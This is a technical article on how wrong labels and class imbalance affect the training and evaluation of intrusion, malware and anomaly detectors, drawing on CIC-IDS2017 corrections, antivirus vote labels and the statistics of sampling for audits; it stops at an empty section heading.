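# Label noise and class imbalance in training and testing learned detectors

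## What labels do in a detector, and three ways they fail

A dataset has label noise when it records the wrong class for some events, and class imbalance when some classes have far more examples than others. Both are common in computer security, where engineers train programs to detect intrusions, malware and other unwanted events, because attacks are rare and nobody has a complete and correct list of them. The human ratings and answer keys that developers use to train and grade language models may contain similar errors.

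### Events, scores and alarms

A detector is a model that scores events and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. An event might be a file, a login or a card payment. In network security it is often a flow, which is a group of packets that pass one observation point within some period and share properties such as source address, destination address and port numbers. The detector scores a flow using its features, which are numbers computed from the flow, such as its duration or the number of bytes it carried. CICFlowMeter, which computed the features in the widely used benchmark CIC-IDS2017, produces about 80 per flow, according to the survey *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025).

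Every event has a true class, here either attack or benign. A label is a record of that class made by a person or program, and it may be wrong. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) describes supervised learning as a process in which the training algorithm receives pairs of features and labels and searches for a function that approximates the link between them. In practice, the algorithm usually starts with a rough scoring function, compares its scores with the labels, adjusts the function to reduce the mismatch, and repeats. It never uses the true class, so when an attack is labeled benign, the algorithm treats a high attack score as a mistake and lowers it.

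The threshold comes afterwards. If scores run from 0 to 1, a threshold of 0.9 gives few alarms. Lowering it to 0.5 can only add alarms, some for attacks that the higher threshold missed and some for harmless traffic. The best threshold depends on how many alarms the analysts can read.

To test a detector, engineers run it on events that they held back from training and sort the results into four cells, which together make up the confusion matrix:

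| | Detector raises an alarm | Detector raises no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| **Real attack** | True positive | False negative (missed attack) |
| **Benign event** | False positive (false alarm) | True negative |

Most of the usual measures are ratios of these cells:

- Recall is the share of real attacks that the detector flags: true positives divided by all real attacks.
- The false-positive rate is the share of benign events that the detector flags: false positives divided by all benign events.
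- Precision is the share of flagged events that are real attacks: true positives divided by all alarms.

Recall and the false-positive rate each use counts from only one row of the table. Precision uses counts from both rows, so it also depends on the base rate, the share of all events that are real attacks.

The rows of the table call for true classes, but testers usually have only labels. Diochnos therefore distinguishes "risk", a model's error rate against the truth, from "disagreement rate", its error rate against labels from a source that may be faulty. A low disagreement rate on bad labels means only that the detector agrees with them. Researchers do not seem to worry about this much. *What Does Normal Even Mean?* (2025) reports an informal, unsystematic review of intrusion-detection papers and guides in which all but one accepted the dataset's categories without question. Because of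 how the review was done, the exact count matters less than the general pattern.

### Detectors that learn only from normal data

Unlike a supervised detector, an anomaly detector can be trained without labelled attacks. It builds a profile of normal activity and scores each new event by how far it departs from that profile, so it might catch a kind of attack nobody has recorded before. CIC-IDS2017 suits this design. It covers five days of traffic from July 2017, and *Early-Stage Anomaly Detection* (2024) notes that Monday's traffic is entirely benign, while Tuesday to Friday mix benign traffic with simulated attacks. An engineer can therefore train on Monday and test on the rest of the week.

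Anomaly detectors also depend on correct labels. Treating Monday's traffic as normal applies one label to the whole day. If an intruder is active during the training period, the intrusion becomes part of the detector's profile of normal traffic. The people who build a test network know when they launched their attacks, but a company recording its own traffic can't be sure that the training period was free of them. Measuring the finished detector's recall also requires labelled attacks.

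Unusual events are also not the same as malicious ones. *Weakly Supervised Anomaly Detection*, a survey by Jiang, Hou and colleagues (2023), leaves out methods that train on normal data alone. It cites earlier work in which such methods did worse than methods that used some known anomalies, because many of the events the normal-only methods flagged were noise or of no interest. Normal traffic is also a broad category. The datasets examined in *What Does Normal Even Mean?* put email, browsing, streaming and downloads into one benign class.

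### Wrong labels, incomplete labels, too few attacks

Two rates describe how often labels are wrong. The missed-attack rate, *a*, is the share of real attacks labelled benign. The false-label rate, *b*, is the share of benign events labelled as attacks. Frénay and Kabán's *A Comprehensive Introduction to Label Noise* lists the usual causes: too little information to decide the class, expert mistakes, categories on which experts reasonably differ, and encoding errors. In security, the labeller is often another program, because engineers reuse alerts from older systems and verdicts from antivirus engines as labels.

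When labels are incomplete, some attacks are labeled and the rest remain unlabeled among the benign events. Jiang and colleagues give the example of card fraud, where complete labels would require someone to review every transaction by hand. The available data instead contain a set of known frauds and a very large number of transactions that nobody has examined.

Much then depends on how the dataset's builders label the remaining traffic. *Machine Learning for Network-based Intrusion Detection Systems* (2021) describes two approaches in CIDDS-001, a dataset from an emulated small-business network. Inside the controlled network, the builders labeled attacks using the times, origins and targets of those they had run themselves, and marked all other traffic as normal. That was reasonable because they controlled the whole environment. They also ran an external server open to anyone on the internet,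 where they could vouch only for traffic to and from machines they controlled. They labeled visits to its public web page "unknown" and any other traffic they could not vouch for "suspicious". These labels reflect the builders' uncertainty, but the paper says they cause trouble in training.

When unmarked examples default to "benign", every unmarked attack gets a wrong label, and the error tends to go unnoticed. This is why Jiang and colleagues remark that one can treat incomplete labels as inaccurate ones. The distinction is still useful, because when labels are only incomplete, the attack labels can be trusted and a benign label means only that nobody has reported anything.

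Class imbalance can be a problem even when every label is right, because the rare class may have too few examples to learn from or to test on. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) uses a version of CIC-IDS2017 that other researchers had corrected, and then removes duplicates and contradictory records. This leaves 1,432,904 benign flows, 104 flows from web attacks and 11 from Heartbleed, an attack on a flaw in a common encryption library. The experiments leave out Heartbleed. The web attacks are split into 72 flows for training and 32 for testing, so a single test flow changes the measured recall by about three percentage points.

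In the same table, the larger imbalance is among the types of attack. Attacks make up about 16% of the cleaned dataset, which is not especially rare, but about 95% of those attack flows come from denial-of-service floods. A detector could therefore do well on attacks overall and be useless against web attacks.

Malware collections are also imbalanced. In *When Label Noise Meets Class Imbalance*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) study the sorting of malicious Android apps into families of related programs. In one dataset they cite, the largest family has 1,530 samples and a small one has 14. Three wrong labels would affect about 0.2% of the samples in the large family but about a fifth of those in the small one.

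### Which events get the wrong label

Two datasets with the same number of wrong labels can differ considerably in which examples are mislabeled. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) describes three standard models of label noise, which differ in what the chance of an error depends on.

**Symmetric noise** flips each label with the same probability, whatever the event. For example, a bug in a script that joins labels to flow records might reverse one label in a hundred at random, for attacks and benign flows alike.

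**Class-conditional noise** depends on the true class and on nothing else about the event. In symbols,

P(label | features, true class) = P(label | true class).

With two classes, if label errors depend only on the true class, two rates describe them. The chance that an attack is labeled benign is *a*, and the chance that a benign event is labeled an attack is *b*. Suppose a team labels traffic from a log of its own attacks and loses a random fifth of the log. Each attack flow then has a 20% chance of being labeled benign, while benign flows keep their correct label, so *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0. Diochnos notes that theorists typically require *a* + *b* to be less than 1. When the sum is 1, attacks and benign events are equally likely to be labeled attacks, so the labels carry no information about the true class.

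**Instance-dependent noise** depends on the event's features as well, so hard cases get wrong labels more often than easy ones. Android malware is an example. Malware writers often obfuscate their code, changing it to frustrate analysis without changing what the program does. They may encrypt its text strings or rename its components. Family labels come mostly from antivirus engines, some of which rely on those strings and names, so two apps from one family can have very different chances of a correct label. Zhang and colleagues cite an analysis of 114,560 apps in which about 63.5% of the malicious ones used obfuscation, and other work in which obfuscation changed the family label of 60% to 75% of samples. An app under the wrong family name still counts as malware, so we can infer little about *a* from these figures.

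The malware authors in this example want to evade scanners, and the wrong labels are a side effect. Diochnos reserves the word "poisoning" for cases where an adversary chooses particular training examples to corrupt.

The pattern of label errors matters as well as their number. In experiments on images and tables of personal data, Islam and colleagues made labels unreliable by degrading the inputs, for instance with blur or missing values. Some popular methods for handling noisy labels then failed in ways they did not when fallible raters introduced a similar amount of noise.

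### A worked example: one million flows

Take 1,000,000 network flows, of which 1,000 are attacks and 999,000 are benign. The base rate is 0.1%. The labelling source misses 20% of the attacks (*a* = 0.2) and gives an attack label to 0.1% of the benign flows (*b* = 0.001). Then:

- 0.2 × 1,000 = 200 attacks carry a benign label, and the other 800 carry the right one.
- 0.001 × 999,000 = 999 benign flows carry an attack label, and the other 998,001 carry the right one.

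| | Attack label | Benign label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Real attack** | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| **Benign flow** | 999 | 998,001 | 999,000 |
| **Total** | 1,799 | 998,201 | 1,000,000 |

The noise here is class-conditional, meaning that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. This assumption simplifies the arithmetic but is probably too optimistic. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020) devised a statistical test in *Beyond Class-Conditional Assumption* and concluded that noise in real datasets is unlikely to take this form. The real-world benchmark they report results on consists of clothing images, so applying their conclusion to network traffic is an inference. It is a plausible one, because the 200 attacks that a real labelling source misses would tend to be the stealthy ones.

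There are 200 + 999 = 1,199 wrong labels, or 0.12% of the total. An error rate this low probably wouldn't stop anyone from using the dataset, even though 999 of the 1,799 flows labeled as attacks, or 56%, are benign. A supervised detector trained on this dataset would therefore learn to recognize attacks from examples that are mostly benign. Of the 998,201 flows labeled benign, only 200, or 0.02%, are attacks.

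The overall error rate is a poor guide because the benign class is 999 times larger than the attack class and dominates the average over both. A source that labeled every flow benign would make only 1,000 errors. Its overall error rate would be lower than that of the source in the example, even though its labels would contain no information about attacks.

With *p* for the base rate, the share of attack labels that are false is

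*b*(1 − *p*) / [*b*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *a*)*p*].

When attacks are rare, even a tiny false-label rate can make a large share of the attack class benign. If the source in the example missed no attacks, 999 of its 1,999 attack labels (50%) would still be false. If it still missed a fifth of attacks but made a tenth as many false attack labels (*b* = 0.0001), about 11% of its attack labels would be false. If half of all flows were attacks, with *a* and *b* as in the example, 10% of all labels would be wrong, but only 0.12% of the attack labels would be false.

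## Producing labels for attacks, malware and anomalies

The worked example assumed that its labelling source missed a fifth of the attacks and labelled one benign flow in a thousand as an attack. In practice, these rates depend on how the labels are produced. Labels from a testbed timetable, a set of detection rules, an analyst and a group of antivirus engines are wrong in different ways and on different events. All of these labels also depend on an earlier decision about what counts as an attack and what kind of object to label.

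### Deciding what to label

Garcia and Valeros (2023), in *Towards a better labeling process for network security datasets*, write that a network label can describe a packet, a flow, an IP address or a user. Packet labels are the most precise. A label on a whole infected computer doesn't separate the malware's traffic from the large amount of traffic that the operating system sends. But packet captures have no official field for a label, and none of the 36 datasets that Garcia and Valeros reviewed labels packets. Eleven label flows. Another 21 give the label only in a file name, a directory name or the documentation, which often amounts to one label for a whole recording. The reviewers could find no usable labels in the remaining four.

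Even a simple attack can produce packets that are hard to label. In a port scan, someone sends connection requests to many of a machine's ports to find out which services it runs. Garcia and Valeros give the example of scanning ten closed ports with Nmap, a common scanning tool. Nmap may send one request to each port, but the operating system may resend each request twice. Ten requests can therefore become thirty packets, twenty of them added by the operating system. If the scan covers UDP ports, which work without a connection, the target also sends back an error message for each closed port. These messages come from a benign machine but exist only because of the attack.

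Garcia and Valeros would call a flow malicious if someone generated it with harmful intent or if it belongs to an attack, even if it is a reply from an uninfected machine. They record separately whether each end of the flow is malicious. Other conventions are also reasonable, and the same flow can have a different true class under a different convention, so some apparent label noise is disagreement about definitions.

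The choice of unit also changes how good a detector appears to be. Garcia and Valeros describe an infected host that sent 15 flows, 5 malicious and 10 benign. The detector flags 3 of the malicious flows and 1 of the benign ones, and from these it raises an alarm about the host. Measured on flows, its recall is 60% and its false-positive rate is 10%, which would make it useless on a busy network. Measured on hosts, its single decision was correct.

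A campaign is an even larger unit, covering a whole intrusion from the first break-in to the theft of files. Many of its flows look harmless on their own. An analyst who has reconstructed the campaign has good reason to label them malicious, but a detector that scores one flow at a time can't infer that label from the flow's features.

### Labelling by timetable

Researchers who need attack labels usually launch the attacks themselves. *Datasets are not Enough* (Guerra, Catania and Veas, 2021), a survey of labelling methods, describes the most common technique, injection timing. The team starts and stops each attack on a controlled network at known times, then labels traffic inside that window as attack and everything else as normal. It can also match flows to the addresses of the attacker and the victim, as the builders of CIDDS-001 did. The method takes little labour because nobody has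 to read the traffic.

Labelling flows by time window requires accurate attack times. If the window is too narrow, attack flows just outside it get a benign label, which raises the missed-attack rate *a*. A window that is too wide raises the false-label rate *b*.

Accurate times don't solve the second problem, which is that an attacking machine also produces ordinary traffic. Suppose the attackers' machines in the worked example made 999 routine name lookups during the attack windows. Labels based only on the attacker's address and the time would mark all 999 as attacks. That alone would produce *b* = 0.001, and more than half of the attack class would be name lookups. Something very similar happened in TON IoT, a dataset of traffic from smart devices. *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets* (Flood, Engelen and colleagues, 2024) found that name lookups (DNS requests) made up 55% of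 the functioning flows in its denial-of-service class and 28% in its cross-site scripting class.

The benign traffic in a testbed often comes from scripts. According to Guerra and colleagues, the builders of CIC-IDS2017 modelled the behaviour of 25 users, who browsed the web, transferred files, logged in to remote machines and sent email. The labels on such traffic should be mostly right, since the builders know which script produced it. But Guerra and colleagues object that controlled networks leave out many details of how real users behave, so even correctly labelled testbed traffic may be easier to classify than real traffic.

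### The CIC-IDS2017 case

The creators of CIC-IDS2017 combined these techniques and documented them well enough for others to check the result. For *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen (2021) examined the raw packets and the source code of CICFlowMeter, the tool that had turned the packets into flows. They found one serious fault in how the tool constructed flows and another in how the dataset's creators labelled them.

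The first fault is that CICFlowMeter ended flows too early for TCP, the protocol that carries most web and email traffic. Each side of a TCP connection sends a packet with a FIN flag when it has no more data to send, and the connection closes only after both have done so. CICFlowMeter closed the flow at the first FIN. The packets that followed, usually an acknowledgement and the second FIN, then matched no open flow, so the tool started a new flow for them. That fragment received the same label as the connection it came from. Engelen and colleagues call these fragments "TCP appendices" and put them at 25.9% of the dataset, or roughly 730,000 of its 2.8 million flows.

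A two-packet fragment left over from the end of an attack connection contains nothing of the attack itself, though one could argue that its attack label is right because it comes from one. Its features mostly reflect how a particular attack tool closes its connections. Engelen and colleagues trained a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, and found that it used details such as header length to tell one attack's fragments from another's, so it could score well on them without having learned anything about attacks.

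The same fault also produced wrong labels. When a leftover fragment timed out, CICFlowMeter sometimes recorded the next flow with its source and destination swapped. The labelling rule depended on flow direction, so it labelled some attack flows as benign.

The second fault was in the labelling rule, which used only addresses and times. With the exception of port scans, the attacks in CIC-IDS2017 need an open connection and some data sent across it. Engelen and colleagues found many flows with an attack label in which the attacker had sent no data at all. The reasons varied:

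- In the web attacks, a few flows carried out most of the attack, each with many attempts inside it, and most of the other flows were empty.
- In the botnet traffic, infected machines tried to reach the computer that controlled them, and it rejected two out of three connections.
- In two slow denial-of-service attacks, the attack seems to have worked. The server had gone down and could no longer answer, so the later connections failed.

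Engelen and colleagues first repaired CICFlowMeter and rebuilt the dataset's flows. They then relabelled flows without attacker data as "attempted" in every attack class except port scans. At each stage they trained a new random forest on 75% of the flows and tested it on the rest. They measured performance with the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R), 2PR/(P + R), which is high only when both are high.

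| Attack class | Flows: original | Flows: rebuilt | Flows: rebuilt and relabelled | F1: original | F1: rebuilt | F1: rebuilt and relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | 1,956 | 2,208 | 738 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.99 |
| Web brute force | 1,507 | 1,365 | 151 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| Cross-site scripting (XSS) | 652 | 679 | 27 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| DoS Slowhttptest | 5,499 | 5,109 | 1,742 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

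Overall accuracy was 0.99 at all three stages, so it does not show the effect of the corrections. The first three classes in the table together make up about 0.15% of the original flows, too few to change overall accuracy much.

The published table's figure of 447,362 attempted flows is probably a mistake. It is exactly the number of flows that the benign class lost in the first step, when the repaired tool joined the fragments back together. The attack classes lost 9,103 flows in the second step, so the relabelling probably changed only a small part of the dataset.

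The rise in F1 does not prove that clean labels produce better detectors, because two other things changed at the same time. In these tests the attempted flows counted as benign, so the detector no longer had to recognise failed connections as attacks. The test set was also relabelled, so the scores before and after were calculated against different labels. Some of the test classes were also tiny, with only a quarter of the 27 XSS flows (about seven) and a quarter of the 151 brute-force flows (about 38).

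Separate evidence indicates that the forest learned something different. On the original data, it recognised botnet traffic partly by RST packets, which break off a connection, so it had learned to spot failed connections. After relabelling, it recognised the Slowhttptest attack partly by the time between packets, a cue a human analyst would also use. Still, the scores can't distinguish better learning from an easier task. That would require testing the forests trained on the original and corrected labels against the same corrected flows.

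Whether an empty connection is an attack depends on the labelling convention. Engelen and colleagues argue that a detector that processes each flow in isolation can't determine whether a failed connection belongs to an attack, so labelling the connection as an attack is inappropriate. Garcia and Valeros's scheme would label the same flow malicious because someone sent it with harmful intent. A burst of failed connections might be very informative for a detector that scores whole hosts. The separate "attempted" label is useful because it leaves the choice to the data's users, although most will still have to put those flows in one class or the other.

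The opposite case, a completed connection whose attack has no effect, occurs in the largest attack class, DoS Hulk. The attack is supposed to tie up a web server by making it hold connections open, but the version the builders used asked the server to close each connection. Engelen and colleagues judge that this made the attack ineffective. The label on all 230,124 original DoS Hulk flows describes what the attacker intended and gives little information about what happened to the server.

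### Later corrections, and who uses them

Other researchers soon found more errors. Lanvin and colleagues, in *Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset and the significant differences in detection performances*, reported mislabelled attacks, along with duplicated and misordered packets. According to Pekar and Jozsa (2024), in *Evaluating ML-Based Anomaly Detection Across Datasets of Varied Integrity*, the mislabelled attacks included port scans. Pekar and Jozsa also counted the duplicates in the raw captures, and their figures come to about 4.6% of all packets.

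Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022), in *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*, examined CIC-IDS2017 and its larger successor, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, and reported previously undocumented errors in how the builders had run the attacks, computed the features, written the documentation and assigned the labels. They were also the first to work out the labelling rules from the published data, correct them and release them. This may be the most useful correction, since other researchers can now check and change the rules.

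A corrected dataset can have faults of its own. Pekar and Jozsa found flows in the Engelen and Lanvin versions that had more than 100 FIN or RST flags, which is very odd for a single connection. They also question whether the repaired tool reflects practice, because commercial flow meters typically close a flow at the first FIN or RST, much as the original CICFlowMeter did. The repaired tool follows the TCP standard more closely, but its output is less like what a company's own equipment would record. So Pekar and Jozsa used different software to build two further versions of the dataset, one in which these flags close a flow and one in which they don't.

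Pekar and Jozsa then trained random forests on the original dataset, the two earlier corrections and their own two versions, and the scores were high on all five. They take this partly as a sign that the model is robust, but they also warn that high scores can hide flaws in the data. The warning matters more, because a model's high score against faulty labels shows only that its predictions match those labels.

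Most published work has used the uncorrected data. Flood and colleagues reviewed 38 papers from 2015 to 2023 that relied on CIC-IDS2017 or similar datasets. They judged that 33 assumed the labels were sound and three more did so in part. They named only two that used corrected versions, though many of the papers came out before the corrections did. These judgements are partly subjective, because few papers discuss label quality and the reviewers had to infer assumptions from the methods. A second reviewer repeated the exercise on a quarter of the papers.

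Some newer work does use corrected data. One example is *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, the 2026 paper whose class counts appeared in the first section, though one paper can't show how common the practice has become. Correcting the data also left far fewer examples of web attacks, a rare class. The original CIC-IDS2017 has 2,180 web-attack flows, the Engelen version has 190, and 104 remained after the 2026 paper's further cleaning.

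The dataset now has at least six versions: the original, the three corrections and the two that Pekar and Jozsa built. Two papers that report results on "CIC-IDS2017" may have used different flows and different labels, so readers can compare their scores only if both papers specify the version.

### The same faults in other datasets

To find out whether problems like those in CIC-IDS2017 were common, Flood and colleagues examined more than 65 attack classes in seven popular datasets. They could not read every flow, so they grouped flows that had nearly the same destination port and byte counts in each direction. They then took an example from each group, found it in the raw packet capture and checked whether its behaviour matched its label.

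They found wrong or doubtful labels in several of the datasets, for several reasons:

- **UNSW-NB15.** The class called "Generic" consists mostly of DNS traffic. The "Fuzzers" class includes supposed attacks that are statistically identical to benign flows.
- **CSE-CIC-IDS2018.** The "Infiltration" class leaves out whole stages of the attack, which carry a benign label instead. It also contains copies of benign flows.
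- **CTU-13.** Some operating-system updates carry a label for malicious adware. The labels in this dataset are unusually detailed, however, which makes such flows easier to find and remove.
- **ISCX 2012.** The documentation describes a denial-of-service attack that overwhelms a server with incomplete web requests. The capture contains ordinary, complete ones.

Three of the datasets also contained failed attacks, in which the attackers had targeted closed ports. One example is the FTP password-guessing class in CSE-CIC-IDS2018, where a closed port would have prevented the attacker from trying any passwords. None of the 38 papers commented on this problem.

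Flood and colleagues also automatically compared each flow's label with the labels of the most similar flows. This check pointed to serious labelling problems in only a minority of classes. Many datasets were weak in a different way, because the flows within a class were nearly identical. The team didn't ask the datasets' creators to confirm either finding.

To see how much this affects results, Flood and colleagues reran CADE, a method that looks for traffic unlike anything in its training data. CADE's original experiments included the time of each flow as a feature. Because the attacks in CSE-CIC-IDS2018 were scheduled in short windows, the time alone can reveal the label. They tested CADE with and without this feature, on both the original data and the version corrected by Liu and colleagues.

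| Unseen attack | Original data, with time | Corrected data, with time | Original data, without time | Corrected data, without time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSH password guessing | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| DoS Hulk | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Infiltration | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

The figures are F1 scores. They are more mixed than Flood and colleagues' statement that performance fell severely in every setting except the original one. The score for password guessing collapsed, but on the other two attacks CADE did about as well on corrected data as it had originally, with or without the time. For Infiltration without the time, the correction raised the score from 0.05 to almost 1. Wrong labels can evidently make a method look worse as well as better, so nobody can adjust old results by subtracting a fixed amount.

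### Alerts, honeypots and analysts

A testbed can't supply labels for a company's real traffic, because nobody knows in advance when the attacks will come. One alternative is to run an existing intrusion detection system over the traffic and use its alerts as labels. Most such systems rely on rules that describe known attacks. If the rule set in the worked example had no rule for 200 of the 1,000 attacks, those 200 would be labeled benign and *a* would be 0.2. Because the mislabeled attacks would be the ones the rules don't cover rather than a random fifth, a detector trained on the labels would tend to miss the same kinds of attack.

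Combining several systems can help when they have different gaps. Guerra and colleagues describe one project that pools the verdicts of several rule-based systems. Another uses an anomaly detector that gives each record degrees of belief that it is normal and that it is an attack, along with a measure of uncertainty. The dataset excludes records without a confident verdict.

The labels that remain should be cleaner, but the hard cases are gone, so a detector that does well on the remaining data may do worse on real traffic.

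Other teams collect attacks with a honeypot, a machine that has no legitimate users and exists to attract attackers. In the projects that Guerra and colleagues describe, all traffic to the honeypot's monitored services counts as malicious. The attacks are real, unlike those in a testbed, but a harmless visitor, such as a search engine's crawler, would also get an attack label. The builders of CIDDS-001 avoided this problem by using the labels "unknown" and "suspicious".

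Human analysts can use context that no rule contains, and Guerra and colleagues report that people still do much of the analysis and labelling of traffic. Few organisations publish how their analysts do this, so outsiders know little about the errors those analysts make. *Network Intrusion Datasets* notes that even experts may struggle to determine a flow's true label, and that anomalous traffic on one network may be normal on another. By contrast, almost anyone can label pictures of cats and dogs, and a crowd of cheap workers can check one another.

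Analysts also rarely start from a random selection of traffic. Several of the visual tools that Guerra and colleagues survey display alerts from intrusion detectors, so the analysts see mainly what those detectors have already flagged. In the worked example, suppose analysts review all 1,799 flows with an attack label without error. They clear the 999 false ones, and the remaining 800 are all real attacks. The 200 missed attacks are still among the 998,201 flows that nobody has opened. Triage has reduced *b* to zero but left *a* at 0.2, so the labels are now incomplete in the sense of the first section. Reading the rest at one minute per flow would take more than 16,600 hours.

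### Antivirus votes

For malware, researchers usually label files, using verdicts from a set of antivirus engines. Many use VirusTotal, a service that scans a file with a large number of engines and returns each one's verdict. Researchers then have to turn the verdicts into a label.

The simplest way to label a file as malicious or benign is to set a threshold on the number of engines that flag it. Suppose 60 engines scan a file and five flag it. A rule that requires three flags labels the file malware, while a rule that requires flags from half of the engines labels it benign. A low threshold raises *b* because a few engines prone to false alarms can put harmless files in the malware class, and a high threshold raises *a* because it misses malware that only a few engines detect. Engines that share signatures will also make the same mistakes, so their votes may not be independent evidence.

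Antivirus labels also depend on when a file is scanned, because vendors need time to analyse a new threat and add a signature for it. A file that few engines flag today may have many flags in a few months. A researcher who scans files on the day of collection will tend to mislabel the newest malware, which is often the malware a detector most needs to learn. Joyce, Amlani and colleagues (2021) allowed for this delay in *MOTIF* by taking malware from reports published up to January 2021 and collecting the antivirus verdicts that August, by which time they expected most signatures to have settled.

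The MOTIF paper mainly addresses the harder question of which family a malicious file belongs to. It defines a family as files that derive from common source code. Vendors often use different names for the same family, so two engines can appear to disagree about a file when they have identified the same family. The 454 families in MOTIF have 968 aliases in total, including 15 for the WannaCry ransomware.

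To measure how good antivirus labels are, Joyce and colleagues needed family labels from some other source. Analysing a new sample by hand takes an expert about ten hours on average, according to earlier work that they cite, so they drew on analyses that experts had already published. They read thousands of reports from 14 security organisations and kept the 644 that gave a detailed technical analysis and named the family of at least one identifiable file. The result was 3,095 Windows malware samples. They then compared these labels with the verdicts from VirusTotal:

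| Result of the antivirus majority vote | Samples | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct family | 1,178 | 38% |
| Wrong family | 719 | 23% |
| No majority | 1,198 | 39% |

Researchers commonly discard samples without a majority. After that step, the vote was correct for 1,178 of the remaining 1,897 samples (62.10%). This more widely quoted figure therefore leaves out more than a third of the malware, probably the more difficult samples.

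AVClass, a popular tool that cleans up the family names given by antivirus engines and picks the most common one, chose the correct family for 46.78% of all samples. The figure rose to only about 51% when Joyce and colleagues gave it their own list of aliases, so most of the errors came from the engines' verdicts rather than from inconsistent names. Engines often gave the name of a related family, of the group behind the attack, or of the software that had packed the file. No engine gave the correct family for 577 samples, so no voting rule could have recovered it.

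AVClass had looked much better in earlier tests. On two older datasets, Drebin and Malheur, it had F1 scores of 0.92 and 0.94 for grouping related files. But the labels in both datasets came from antivirus majority votes, so the tests compared one way of counting votes with another. Grouping is also easier than naming, because a tool can group related files correctly and still give the group the wrong name.

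The MOTIF figures probably overstate the error on everyday malware. Security companies write reports about threats they consider important, and nearly a third of the samples come from groups that carry out targeted attacks. Without those samples, the majority vote was right 68% of the time, which is better but still far below the high accuracy researchers had assumed. As with the Android apps in the first section, we can learn little about *a* from wrong family names, and we can't estimate *b* from MOTIF because it has no benign files.

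### Anomalies without an attacker

Anomaly detectors also monitor time series, such as server load and machine sensor readings, for anomalies that aren't caused by attacks. Each label marks a period as abnormal, so an annotator has to decide when the period begins, but a slow failure may have no obvious starting point. If the annotator marks the moment when the machine stopped, a correct detection an hour earlier counts as a false alarm.

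When a system is recorded until it breaks, the anomaly tends to fall near the end of the series. Flood and colleagues mention this "run-to-failure bias" in Yahoo S5, a time-series benchmark. A method that always flags the last few readings could then score well without detecting anything, even if every label is correct.

Errors in anomaly labels are also hard to spot from the data alone. For comparison with the network datasets, Flood and colleagues ran their automated label check on general anomaly benchmarks, most of them real data. In a thyroid disease dataset, 60% of the anomalies looked more like their normal neighbours than like one another, as did 30% in a mammography dataset. The labels may be wrong, or the anomalies may be hard to distinguish from normal cases. Flood and colleagues say they can't tell which without the original data.

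## Measuring how many labels are wrong

Engelen and colleagues found the faults in CIC-IDS2017 by reading packets and source code. This shows what went wrong in one dataset, but the error rates of other datasets still have to be measured. To estimate the missed-attack rate *a* and the false-label rate *b*, auditors relabel a sample of events more carefully and compare the results with the original labels. The procedure is much the same for network flows, malware and the answer keys of AI benchmarks. *Network Intrusion Datasets* reports that most creators of such datasets discuss no limitations, so users of intrusion data often have to do the audit themselves.

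### The steps of an audit

An audit starts with a written rule for what belongs in each class, including the awkward cases. For example, an audit of network flows would need a rule for whether a failed connection from an attacker's machine counts as an attack. RVL-CDIP contains 400,000 scanned pages from tobacco litigation, sorted into 16 types such as letter, memo and invoice. Its creators never published definitions of the types, so Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, read 1,000 pages of each type to see what it contained and wrote their own rules. Cheques made up 8.8% of the budget pages and 3.8% of the invoices, so they assigned cheques to "budget".

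The auditors then draw a random sample and label it without seeing the old labels, since someone who knows that a flow has an attack label may look harder for an attack. At least two people should label each flow independently, using better evidence than the original labeller had, such as raw packets. They discuss the flows they disagree on or pass them to a third person. They also need an "undecided" option so that their guesses aren't mistaken for findings.

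Larson and Leach's annotators, seven student volunteers, knew the old labels. They worked through batches of pages labelled as a single type and marked whether each page fitted it. The project lead reviewed every "no" and "unsure" but only a sample of the "yes" answers. Showing annotators the old labels and checking only some "yes" answers probably both make the old labels look somewhat better than they are. Even so, the team found errors in about 10.5% of the labels across all 400,000 pages, ranging from 1.5% for résumés to 31% for letters. About half of the wrongly labelled pages fitted none of the 16 types, so moving them to another type would not fix them.

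### How many flows to check

If auditors draw 1,000 flows at random from the million in the worked example, they should expect 1.2 wrong labels on average, and about 30% of such samples would contain none. They would learn only that the overall error rate is low, which is a poor guide when attacks are rare.

It is better to sample the two labels separately. In a sample of 300 flows labelled as attacks, about 167 will be benign. That is 56%, with a 95% interval from 50% to 61%, so the dataset has between 900 and 1,100 false attack labels. Measuring the error rate among attack labels takes a few days of work.

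Hidden attacks are much harder to measure. Only 200 of the 998,201 flows labelled benign are attacks, or about one in 5,000. The chance of finding none of them in *n* random checks is roughly

(1 − 0.0002)ⁿ,

which falls to 5% when *n* is about 15,000. At one minute per flow, the auditors would spend 250 hours to have a 95% chance of finding even one hidden attack.

To turn the results into *a* and *b*, let *A* and *B* be the numbers of flows labelled attack and benign. Let *f* be the share of checked attack labels that are false, and *h* the share of checked benign labels that hide an attack. Then

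*a* = *Bh* / [*A*(1 − *f*) + *Bh*]

*b* = *Af* / [*Af* + *B*(1 − *h*)].

If the auditors find three hidden attacks in the 15,000 checks, which is the expected number, the formulas give *a* = 0.20 and *b* = 0.001. Both match the true rates, but the estimate of *a* is based on only three attacks, and its 95% interval runs from about 5% to 42%. If the auditors find none, there could still be 200 hidden attacks, because a common rule of thumb puts the 95% upper limit on the rate of hidden attacks at 3/*n* after *n* clean checks. To estimate the number of hidden attacks to within 20%, the auditors would have to check about 320,000 flows.

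These intervals account only for sampling error. In an earlier study, Larson and colleagues sampled 16,000 pages of RVL-CDIP and estimated that 8.1% were wrongly labelled. The later review of every page in the same part of the dataset found 8.97%, and sampling error of about 0.4 points is too small to explain the difference. Larson and Leach suggest that annotators who see a whole category come across more borderline pages, and that some errors become apparent only when they look across many documents.

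### Checking the suspicious flows first

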